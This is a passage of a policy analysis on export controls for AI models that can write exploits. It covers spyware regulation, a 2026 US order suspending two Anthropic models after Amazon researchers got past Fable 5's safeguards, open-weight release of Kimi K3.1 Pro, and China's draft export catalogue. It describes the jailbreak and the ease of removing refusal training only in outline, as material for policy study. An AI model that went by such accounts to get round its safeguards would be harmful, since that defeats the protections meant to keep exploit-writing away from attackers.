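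The listing still seems to have hurt NSO. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that it had "significantly dented" the company's finances. Tech Policy Press estimates that NSO spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024, which suggests that it badly wanted the restrictions lifted. But nobody has separated the listing's effects from those of other measures against the company. Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy its companies' hacking tools from 102 to 37 in the same month as the listing, Apple and WhatsApp sued NSO, and a 2023 executive order effectively barred the US government from buying Pegasus.

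The pressure may not last. In May 2025 American officials said the Trump administration would not seek to remove NSO from the list, but American investors have since bought the company. Its new executive chairman, David Friedman, was President Trump's bankruptcy lawyer and later his ambassador to Israel. In a letter released by her office, Representative Summer Lee asked the Commerce Department about the purchase and any use of NSO's spyware by federal police. In December 2025 the administration lifted sanctions on three executives linked to Intellexa, a rival company, according to Villpress' *NSO Group's 2025 Transparency Report Draws Criticism*. In May 2026 Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* reported that privacy advocates feared NSO would be next.

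The wider spyware market has not obviously shrunk. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) identified 561 companies, investors, individuals and other participants in 46 countries between 1992 and 2024, up from 435 in their previous survey. Much of the increase comes from better research, since only 43 of the 130 new entries began in 2024. The count also does not measure how much spyware the participants sold, or how much they would have sold without controls.

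The number of American investors in the sample rose from 11 to 31 in 2024. In early 2025 an American firm invested in Candiru, an Israeli spyware company that had been on the Entity List since 2021. It could do so because the list restricts exports but not investment. Candiru has also changed its name four times, according to Dark Reading's *Commercial Spyware Use Roars Back Despite Sanctions*, and now calls itself Saito Tech.

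Resellers make spyware sales harder to trace. Graham and colleagues found ten resellers in Mexico alone, some of which had sold Pegasus to government agencies under misleading contracts that hid the product and its maker. A licensing officer who approves a sale to one of these firms may not know who will operate the spyware.

### The problem for AI that writes exploits

BIS wrote the 2021 rule before general-purpose models were good at writing exploits, and the rule fits them awkwardly. It controls software "specially designed" or modified to generate intrusion software. It would probably cover a model further trained for that purpose, and it could cover a framework like HexStrike AI unless the developer had published it. It probably wouldn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, because that model's hacking ability comes from general skill at coding.

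A government could close this gap by controlling every system capable of generating intrusion software. But the rule could then apply to every foreign customer of a capable coding model, when BIS had expected it to produce 170 licence applications a year. Many of these customers would be defenders looking for flaws in their own systems. Waiting a month for a licence could be dangerous for them, since criminals may be planning attacks within about a week of a flaw's disclosure.

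The exemption for vulnerability disclosure solves only part of the problem. If a model finds a flaw and explains how to exploit it, its operator can send the explanation to a foreign software maker under the exemption, just as the Chicago researcher could send her notes. Giving that software maker access to the model is different, because the model can find flaws in other people's software too. Defenders need this general ability, but it also makes the model useful to attackers.

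ACE's rule on unauthorised use may be a better starting point for AI. Like the general purpose criterion for chemicals, a rule based on whether the target's owner consents can allow penetration testing and forbid criminal hacking without having to distinguish between the tools used.

The company that runs the model still has to find out whether the owner agreed. It could ask for a contract with the owner or proof that the customer controls the network. That is feasible for a few hundred vetted organisations, but much harder for millions of ordinary users, some of whom will lie. A vetted customer might also pass its access on to someone else, as spyware resellers do. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) finds that some intermediaries also supply legitimate security research and defensive tools, so banning all of them would disrupt that work too.

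## The US export order against two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government required a licence for foreigners to use two general-purpose AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its rules on hacking software had never required this. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all users worldwide, and most waited more than two weeks to regain access. The government already had a rule on exporting AI models, but it covered a different kind of transaction and nobody was enforcing it.

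### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule dealt mainly with advanced chips but also added model weights to the control list, as entry 4E091 (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It left out published weights, which nobody can contain, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

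The rule concerned possession of a model's weights. A company would have needed a licence, with some exceptions, to send the weights of a leading closed model abroad. A customer in Paris who used a model running in Virginia never received the weights, so the rule did not apply.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. One version of the department's press release said it had "announced" a rescission and the other said "initiated". Commerce later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that it had only begun the process. GAO knew of no further steps when it issued its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), on 12 May 2026. The rule was therefore still legally in effect on that date.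 The law firm Mayer Brown correctly describes a policy of not enforcing the rule, while Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) wrongly treats it as rescinded.

GAO also found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warns exporters that the government has five years to bring a case, so those who relied on the press release still run some risk.

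In June 2026, Commerce was concerned about what foreign customers might get a hosted model to do for them. Enforcing the Diffusion Rule would not have addressed that concern, because those customers did not need the model's weights.

### From the bypass to the return of access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work.

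Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also develops its own models, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary.

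At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter immediately required a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept its other models online.

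That explanation is more convincing for Fable 5, which had a large public user base, than for Mythos 5, whose few users were organisations Anthropic had already vetted. But those organisations also employ foreigners, and the order took effect immediately. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense daily talks over the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. It allowed organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again without a licence. Fable 5 remained under export control, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June,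 and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government's legal ground was diversion, the risk that a product sold to one customer ends up with another, in this case foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the concern, given what the models could reportedly do to other people's computers. According to Axios, the administration also said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

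Anthropic disputed how much the bypass exposed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same evening, says the letter gave no details of the security concern. As the company understood it, the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

Anthropic's defence depends on how it sets its filters, which it calls classifiers. They block dangerous requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, but also many that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A jailbreak (a method of getting past safeguards) may unlock only requests within that margin, and Anthropic said this was true of Amazon's technique. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, despite thousands of hours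 of testing before launch by the company, governments and outside groups.

The company later gave the same material to other models, and eight of them, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If that finding is right, a foreign spy who lost access to Fable 5 on Friday evening could have got the demonstration from another model within minutes. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, argues more broadly that other models reach similar capabilities with more sophisticated harnesses, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work. Schneier also assumes that rival developers are at most a few months behind.

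Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion. Its test shows that weaker models could match what Amazon's researchers obtained, but not what a skilled attacker might have obtained from the much stronger model behind the safeguards by developing the same technique further. A cautious official could treat a small flaw in the safeguards as a sign of larger ones.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why this was an emergency, because Commerce could probably have asked for the new classifier without suspending the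 models first.

### The legal steps in the order

The US controls exports of dual-use goods under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues under it. Normally, BIS publishes a list of controlled products, and exporters check whether their products are on it. The order against Anthropic followed a different process, which had four steps.

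The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, even if the product isn't on any control list. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to particular Chinese buyers, often before issuing public rules.

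The letter needed a legal basis. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence user or use in certain countries, including China and Russia. This provision is related to the weapons catch-all controls.

Commerce also cited section 4817(b)(1) of the act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It cited the provision to bring the models themselves under control, since no enforced entry on the list covered them.

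Finally, the deemed export rule extended the letter's restrictions to foreigners who were already in the United States. The rule, which also causes problems for biosecurity testers, does not count citizens or permanent residents as foreigners.

The order's scope was broader than its reason supports. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but the order applied equally to a hospital in Canada and a spy agency in Russia. Mayer Brown calls this worldwide reach unprecedented. The best justification for it is that Russian intelligence would not sign up under its own name, and a company that cannot tell a Canadian from a Russian cannot apply a rule that names only Russia. But that reasoning would also justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online service that a hostile agency might find useful.

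### Is sending a prompt an export?

Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code. The model runs on a computer in the United States and sends back a page of text. The order treated the engineer's access as an export of the model.

The main argument against that view is that a user such as the engineer never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions are still on the BIS website. The House's bill to extend the rules to remote access also suggests that the current rules don't cover it.

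Commerce could answer that access lets a foreigner copy the model through distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. But the deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write, and excludes object code, the version a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code. According to Harvard Law Review, it is hard to see why laborious copying should count for models when it does not count for ordinary programs.

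A stronger argument for Commerce is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, an idea the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised. The 2021 rule on hacking tools is a plausible example, because it controls know-how for developing intrusion software. If Fable 5 explained step by step how to build a working exploit for a phone, that explanation might need a licence for some recipients. Controlling answers also makes practical sense, because an intelligence service that wants working exploits can get them from a hosted model without holding the weights.

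This argument does not justify the June letter, however. The letter named the two models but did not specify which controlled items their answers would help to develop. It also required a licence before the engineer in Toronto had asked anything. Most answers from Fable 5 have nothing to do with exploits, so a rule based on this argument would have to apply to particular requests and recipients.

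Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the government's legal authority plausible, but he wrote that a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Under the current regulations, an ordinary prompt is probably not an export. The order had a stronger legal basis for foreign employees who handle the weights, since they receive the technology itself.

If Congress enacts the remote access bill, BIS will have clear power over remote use of controlled items, but it will still need to explain why a given model is a controlled item. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do this by publishing the technical features that concern it under 0Y521, a holding category in the control list. Developers could then test their models against the published description before launch.

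### Speed and precision

The order stopped access very quickly. Three days after the launch, nobody outside Anthropic could use either model. By comparison, the Wassenaar entries on hacking software took more than eight years to reach American law. The order worked quickly partly because the letter was secret and partly because the models were hosted. Unlike a government trying to call back a shipment of thiodiglycol, Anthropic could end every customer's access at once.

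The order was poorly targeted. It was supposed to keep a capability from a few intelligence services, but it removed a general-purpose product from everyone, including Americans. It also took Mythos 5 from the partners who were using it to find and repair flaws in critical software. The two-week interruption to those repairs may have done little harm, and nobody has linked an attack to it, but it affected the people the policy was meant to protect.

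Commerce could have sought a narrower remedy by asking Anthropic to send all of Fable 5's security-related requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, until the new classifier was ready. The system now sends requests there when Fable 5's classifiers block them. Lawyers, students and most programmers would hardly have noticed the change, and it need not have affected Mythos 5. It is unknown whether Anthropic would have agreed, because neither side has published a full account of their communications before the letter.

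The order also applied to only one supplier while comparable products remained on sale. The June letter, however precise about Anthropic, might therefore do little to restrict access to the capability.

### The cost to allies

The Spectator Australia's *America’s Anthropic blackout won’t make the world safer* (2026) complained that the order treated a researcher in London, a developer in Tokyo and a company in Berlin as equally dangerous. Axios reported that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of allies, who had no part in the decision. Approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing partners abroad.

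Some foreign developers used the order to promote their own models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that the Chinese company Z.ai released a downloadable model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order and promised access without borders. A Japanese laboratory, Sakana, advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser read these launches as responses to the order. The advertising surely was, but models cannot be trained that quickly, so these must already have been close to release.

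They also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, where the share of Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and low prices explain it at least as well as fear of Washington. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen to shop around, so they may not be typical. There is therefore little evidence so far that the order drove allies away. But a hospital or bank that suddenly lost access to its supplier's model on a Friday evening does have a reason to keep one that nobody can switch off.

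The order locked a smaller share of the American laboratories' engineers out of their own models than they claim. They say it locked out most of them, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, but many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. Still, a company that loses even a fifth of its engineers for two weeks will find its safety work harder.

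### Congress, the courts and the missing reasons

The government never published the letter, the evidence or the standard it applied. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard, whether anyone had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what would have to change before the government restored access. A published rule would normally answer these questions before anyone had to comply with it.

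Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered some of them before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said such assessments came from CAISI.

Kessler also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but he said "is informed" letters do not need their approval. That may be right for such letters in general, but Section 4817, the other legal ground, has its own procedure. The four House members had asked specifically whether Commerce had followed it.

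The lack of stated reasons also raised suspicion about the government's motives. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had provoked the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. The government's treatment of OpenAI later that month suggests that a grudge was not the whole explanation, but outsiders have no good way to tell because the letter is secret.

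Rasser's criticism does not depend on Amazon's motive. Amazon, which has its own commercial interests, took a claim to senior officials, and the government acted on it before any known outside check. Even if Amazon was right, a rival with a weaker claim could try the same thing.

One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order in Washington, DC, on 23 June. Legion, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It asked the judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Its central claim was that the order went beyond the powers Congress had granted (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion also argued that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which the law on economic sanctions protects from control.

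A week later the government withdrew the order, and Legion regained access without a judgment. No ruling appears to have followed. A court might now dismiss the case as moot because there is nothing left to decide. Legion's best reply would be that the government could issue a similar order again. Kessler's testimony supports that argument, since he told Congress that BIS still has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. Unless a court or Congress takes up the question, the legal theory behind the order remains untested, and the government could rely on it again.

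### A voluntary framework, or a licence?

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary procedure. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that, under the order, national security agencies build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack computers. A developer may ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to qualify. If it is, the developer can give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

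Under section 3(c), the order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". According to Just Security, it could not lawfully have authorised such a system, because it invokes no statute that would support one. Formally, a developer can decline the whole procedure and release its model.

That freedom soon looked doubtful. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at the government's request to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day, cites the two cases as proof that the voluntary programme was an involuntary system of prior approval. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches much the same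 conclusion from the other side of American politics.

Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a developer that refuses. The executive order sets no penalty. But when Kessler was asked in July how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS could limit their models if they did not follow the order's procedure. That threat makes the procedure close to mandatory.

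The arrangement gives developers less certainty than a licence would. A company with a licence knows what it may do, and the government usually needs a reason to revoke the licence. Cooperation may lower the risk of an order, but Anthropic worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release and still lost the model three days after launch. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary system that acts after the fact.

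The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public benchmark of hacking ability could help developers tune their models to pass it and show attackers which skills matter. Those risks do not justify keeping the procedure secret, including its deadlines and any right to reply.

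NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* finds the executive order more promising, because a proper licensing law would need a government test of dangerous capability anyway. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a clear and fair process. Rasser proposes a review agency with its own legal powers that would check claims like Amazon's and choose a remedy proportionate to the danger. The United States and allied countries could eventually accept each other's findings.

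Such a law would delay developers, and a slow agency could hold back models that defenders need. If a developer planned to publish a model's weights, the agency would also have to finish its review before the release, because a shutdown order like the one Commerce issued for Fable 5 would not work once the weights were public.

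## Open-weight models: Kimi K3.1 Pro and the draft Chinese export controls

On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that scores 81 per cent on a hacking test. Nobody can now cut off all access to the model, whereas Anthropic ended every customer's access to Fable 5 in one evening in June. Nineteen days before the release, the Chinese government had proposed export controls on large AI models, with special treatment for open ones.

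### What a developer gives up by publishing

Once a model's weights are public, a recall depends on users giving up their own copies. Most car owners cooperate with a recall of faulty brakes because they want the repair, but the people who would use a model for attacks have a reason to keep the faulty version, since the fault is what makes it useful to them.

Checks on users fail for much the same reason. A download site could require proof of identity, but anyone who passes the check can then give the files to others.

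The developer also cannot see how people use a model that they download and run themselves. If the criminals behind PROMPTSPY had used such a model instead of Gemini, its developer would have had no record of their requests.

Undoing a model's refusal training takes far less computing power than creating the model did, so a regulator has to judge an open-weight model by what it can do without its refusals.

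Hardware is still an obstacle. *China's "AI ban" shakes the world* (Rong, 2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill a terabyte of memory, roughly what a server with eight high-end AI chips can hold. Most honest users will rent such a model from a hosting company, which can check its customers and keep logs. But a ransomware gang can afford to rent a bare server and install the model itself.

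Publishing a model's weights is permanent, so the timing matters. A developer that hosts a model can watch for misuse and publish the weights later. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later, which left little time for patterns of misuse to appear. But during a longer wait, hospitals and banks that want to keep their data on their own machines cannot use the model, and a rival may publish something similar first.

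### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge it still has, and users can strip out the refusals. A developer that intends to publish the model's weights therefore has to limit what the model learns. Training-data filtering does this by removing dangerous material from the text before training begins. If the filter works, users can't recover the knowledge because the model never learned it.

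Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the filtering removed about a sixth of what would have been a 57.5-point improvement.

By the same numbers, the model's failures doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent of the test. If the new failures are on the hardest tasks, such as combining several exploits, the filter may have achieved more than the average suggests. But an attacker can usually try again. If failures were purely random, a second attempt would raise the success rate from 81 to 96 per cent. The real gain is probably smaller, because a model that lacks a piece of knowledge will tend to fail the same task repeatedly. Still, 81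 per cent is a high score for a model that anyone can download.

The modest effect makes sense if hacking ability comes largely from general coding skill, as Anthropic concluded about Claude Mythos Preview. A model that has learned how a program manages memory has also learned much of what it needs to find ways that program can fail. Removing hacking manuals from the training data does not remove this knowledge, and removing enough code to eliminate it would ruin the model for programmers.

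Filtering looks more promising in biology, where dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for small models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

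That weakness probably matters more for hacking. Moonshot removed the material from its training data, but much of it is still on the internet, where an attacker can find it and give it to the model. Defenders who test their own networks lose the same 9.5 points and can recover them the same way. On this evidence, filtering is worth doing before an open release because it still works after the model's refusals are removed, but it does not make a strong coding model safe to publish.

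### Publication and free speech in American law

American export law would probably not have stopped this release even if Moonshot had been an American company. The regulations do not apply to most "published" software and technology, meaning material that the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on. Material posted on an open website counts as published. The AI Diffusion Rule likewise excluded published weights.

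As with the Chicago researcher's notes, the exclusion treats wider disclosure more leniently, since sending weights privately to one foreign partner may need an export licence and publishing them does not. A developer might lose the exclusion if its terms forbade users to redistribute the weights, but many open-weight models have permissive licences that allow redistribution. For example, Rong notes that DeepSeek released V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which lets people copy, alter and sell the material.

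The Bureau of Industry and Security could narrow the exclusion, as it has done for gun files. Since 2020, posting certain ready-to-use files for making firearms with a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine has required a licence, even though posting would otherwise make the files "published". A similar exception for dangerous weights would need only a new regulation. The developer could then argue in court that the regulation violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

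The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States controlled exports of encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him, two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts are especially suspicious of such requirements because officials can silence someone by delaying or refusing permission without good reason.

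The judges also stressed that their decision was narrow and that they had not found all software expressive. The court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, and the rehearing never produced a decision.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protected his source code as an "expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". But it left open whether he could post the programs, and sent the case back to the lower court to weigh the government's security interests. It also accepted that what a program does can justify regulating it.

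Neither case settles the legal status of model weights, and no American court appears to have done so since. Bernstein and Junger wrote source code that other programmers could read. Weights are produced by training, and a person can learn little by reading two trillion numbers, so they are more like object code than source code. But researchers publish weights to share their results, and others study them to learn how models work.

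A rule is more likely to survive a court challenge if it concerns what the weights can do. A court would probably ask whether the government had a substantial interest, whether that interest was unrelated to suppressing ideas, and whether the rule restricted more speech than necessary. Preventing attacks on hospitals would easily meet the first two requirements. A rule that covered every large model would have more trouble with the third, because many of those models add nothing to an attacker's abilities. A rule with a published test, a short deadline and an appeal would have a better chance than a secret letter like the one Anthropic received.

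### Where controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Public weights are a poor target for controls because they have no single supplier. The steps before and after publication differ considerably in how many suppliers they have and how easy they are to bypass.

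| Step | What a government can require | What gets past the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Licences for exports of advanced chips | Smuggled chips, and methods that need fewer of them |
| Deciding to publish | Testing before release, and security against theft | Releases from countries without such a rule |
| Hosting an open model for others | Customer checks and logs | Users who install the model on their own or rented servers |
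| Helping a weapons programme | A ban on support by a country's own people and companies | Foreigners, and people who hide what they do |
| Acting on the model's answers | Licences for chemical precursors, screening of DNA orders | Uncontrolled materials, and hacking, which needs no materials |

The decision to publish is the most valuable of these steps to influence because everything after it is harder to influence. It is also the step a government can influence least when the developer is in another country. American chip controls can make it more expensive for a Chinese laboratory to train a model, but they do not affect whether the laboratory gives the finished model away.

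Checks on materials can still stop someone who uses a downloaded model to help make a nerve agent, but patching the targeted system is often the only remaining protection against hacking.

### What China's Announcement No. 48 would control

Many of the developers that a rule on publication would have to cover are in China. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports: 23 in AI, 5 in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. Of these, 14 would be banned and 26 restricted, according to CCTV News' *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson answers questions* (2026). Exporters can apply for a licence to export restricted technologies but not banned ones.

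Rong reports three thresholds for large models, any one of which would make a model's core technology restricted:

- training that used at least 10^26 operations;
- at least two trillion parameters;
- performance among the top ten models in the world.

A model of any size can also fall under the controls because of the data it was trained on. *What is going on with “China's AI ban”?* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, explains that the draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". These are the two most sensitive classes in Chinese data law.

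The draft sets separate thresholds for AI agents. One covers planning technology that can split a task into at least 20 steps, with at least 80 per cent accuracy in the split and 90 per cent success on the parts. Another covers systems in which at least 60 agents work together. A high-performance agent moves from the restricted list to the banned list if it is mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft combines a list of capabilities with a test of purpose, but its purpose test only raises the level of control.

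The draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would restrict the export of AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. According to CCTV News, the ministry's spokesperson warned that the malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical systems or evade national defences, and that non-state groups might obtain it. Resolution 1540 responds to much the same fear, that non-state groups might obtain weapons of mass destruction.

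The draft also bans exports of some technology for working with dangerous microbes, putting it in the same category as malicious code. That category also includes a method of making perovskite solar panels, a promising new type. The Chinese government evidently bans some exports because they are dangerous and others mainly because they are valuable, so the shared category is weak evidence that it endorses the biological analogy.

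The division between attack and discovery is hard to apply to a general model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose coding skill is useful for both. Its ability to find flaws would make it restricted, while its ability to write malicious code that exploits them might make it banned. The ministry has said that most of the entries have specific technical indicators, which will matter a great deal for such a model.

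### Access, installation and open release

The draft controls mostly apply when technology moves from China to another country. Selling access to a model does not count as such a move, so a foreign company can use a restricted Chinese model through an API (a connection between two programs), a website or an app without an export licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports that the draft covers overseas deployment but excludes API access.

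| What the Chinese company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells foreigners access to a restricted model through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Export licence |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud servers abroad, at relatively controllable risk | Automatic licence or similar easing |
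| Publishes AI technology as open source | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| Transfers technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

Under the draft controls, open publication counts as an export, but the exporter can usually publish as soon as it has reported the release. Once published, the technology is no longer controlled. Caixin's *China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies* (2026) also distinguishes models that are already open, which the draft does not affect, from future releases, which can get automatic licences.

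The draft scrutinises limited exports more closely than open releases, which is the wrong way round for preventing misuse. A company that installs a restricted model for one foreign hospital has to apply for an ordinary licence, and an official can ask who the hospital is. If the company gives the same weights to everyone, including people the official would have refused, it gets the licence automatically. The draft makes more sense as industrial policy, because open releases win users and influence for Chinese companies, and the ministry says it wants to encourage them.

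China's draft would control the transfer of the technology itself, but not foreigners' use of hosted models. The June order against Anthropic did nearly the opposite by requiring a licence for that use. The Chinese approach is closer to the ordinary meaning of an export, but the provider would have to stop foreign criminals from using a Chinese model online.

Rong traces part of the Chinese policy to the case of Manus, an AI agent company that developed its technology in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said the deal was over. Officials who wanted to prevent another such sale had good reason to control transfers of ownership, but those controls have little effect on whether a ransomware gang can download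 a model.

### The registration duty and the comment period

One part of Announcement No. 48 took effect immediately. From 16 October until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register on a Ministry of Commerce website before they export any of the listed technologies. The requirement covers exports already under way on 16 October. It applies when a company sells the rights to a technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can also require registration in other cases.

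Companies have to decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list. They then report the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the expected value. These requirements make sense for a sale to one buyer, but nobody can name all the recipients of an open release or say what they will do with the model.

Yuyuan Tantian reported that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had already registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) dates the report to 22 October, six days after the announcement. It describes the outcome as an approval, but the official text requires only registration. The speed suggests that the registration requirement has not hindered open releases much so far, though the example comes from an outlet with an interest in reassuring the industry.

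The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. As of early December, the two ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue, so the registration duty remains in force and the thresholds could still change. Lawyers who took part in earlier consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had repeatedly adjusted some of the AI entries as the technology developed. The lawyers said companies now mainly wanted to know whether more detailed guidance would follow.

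### Why the thresholds are weak

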